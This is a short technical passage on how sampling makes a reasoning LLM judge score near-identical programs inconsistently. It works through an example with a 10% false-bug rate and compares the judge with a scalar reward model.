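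Sampling also introduces a new kind of error on near-identical responses. Suppose the judge wrongly reports a bug in 10% of its attempts. If it reasons once about a correct program and once about a copy with a renamed variable, it will give them clearly different scores 18% of the time. A scalar reward model would probably score the two almost equally. Averaging over more attempts reduces this error, but the judge must write its reasoning again for each one.
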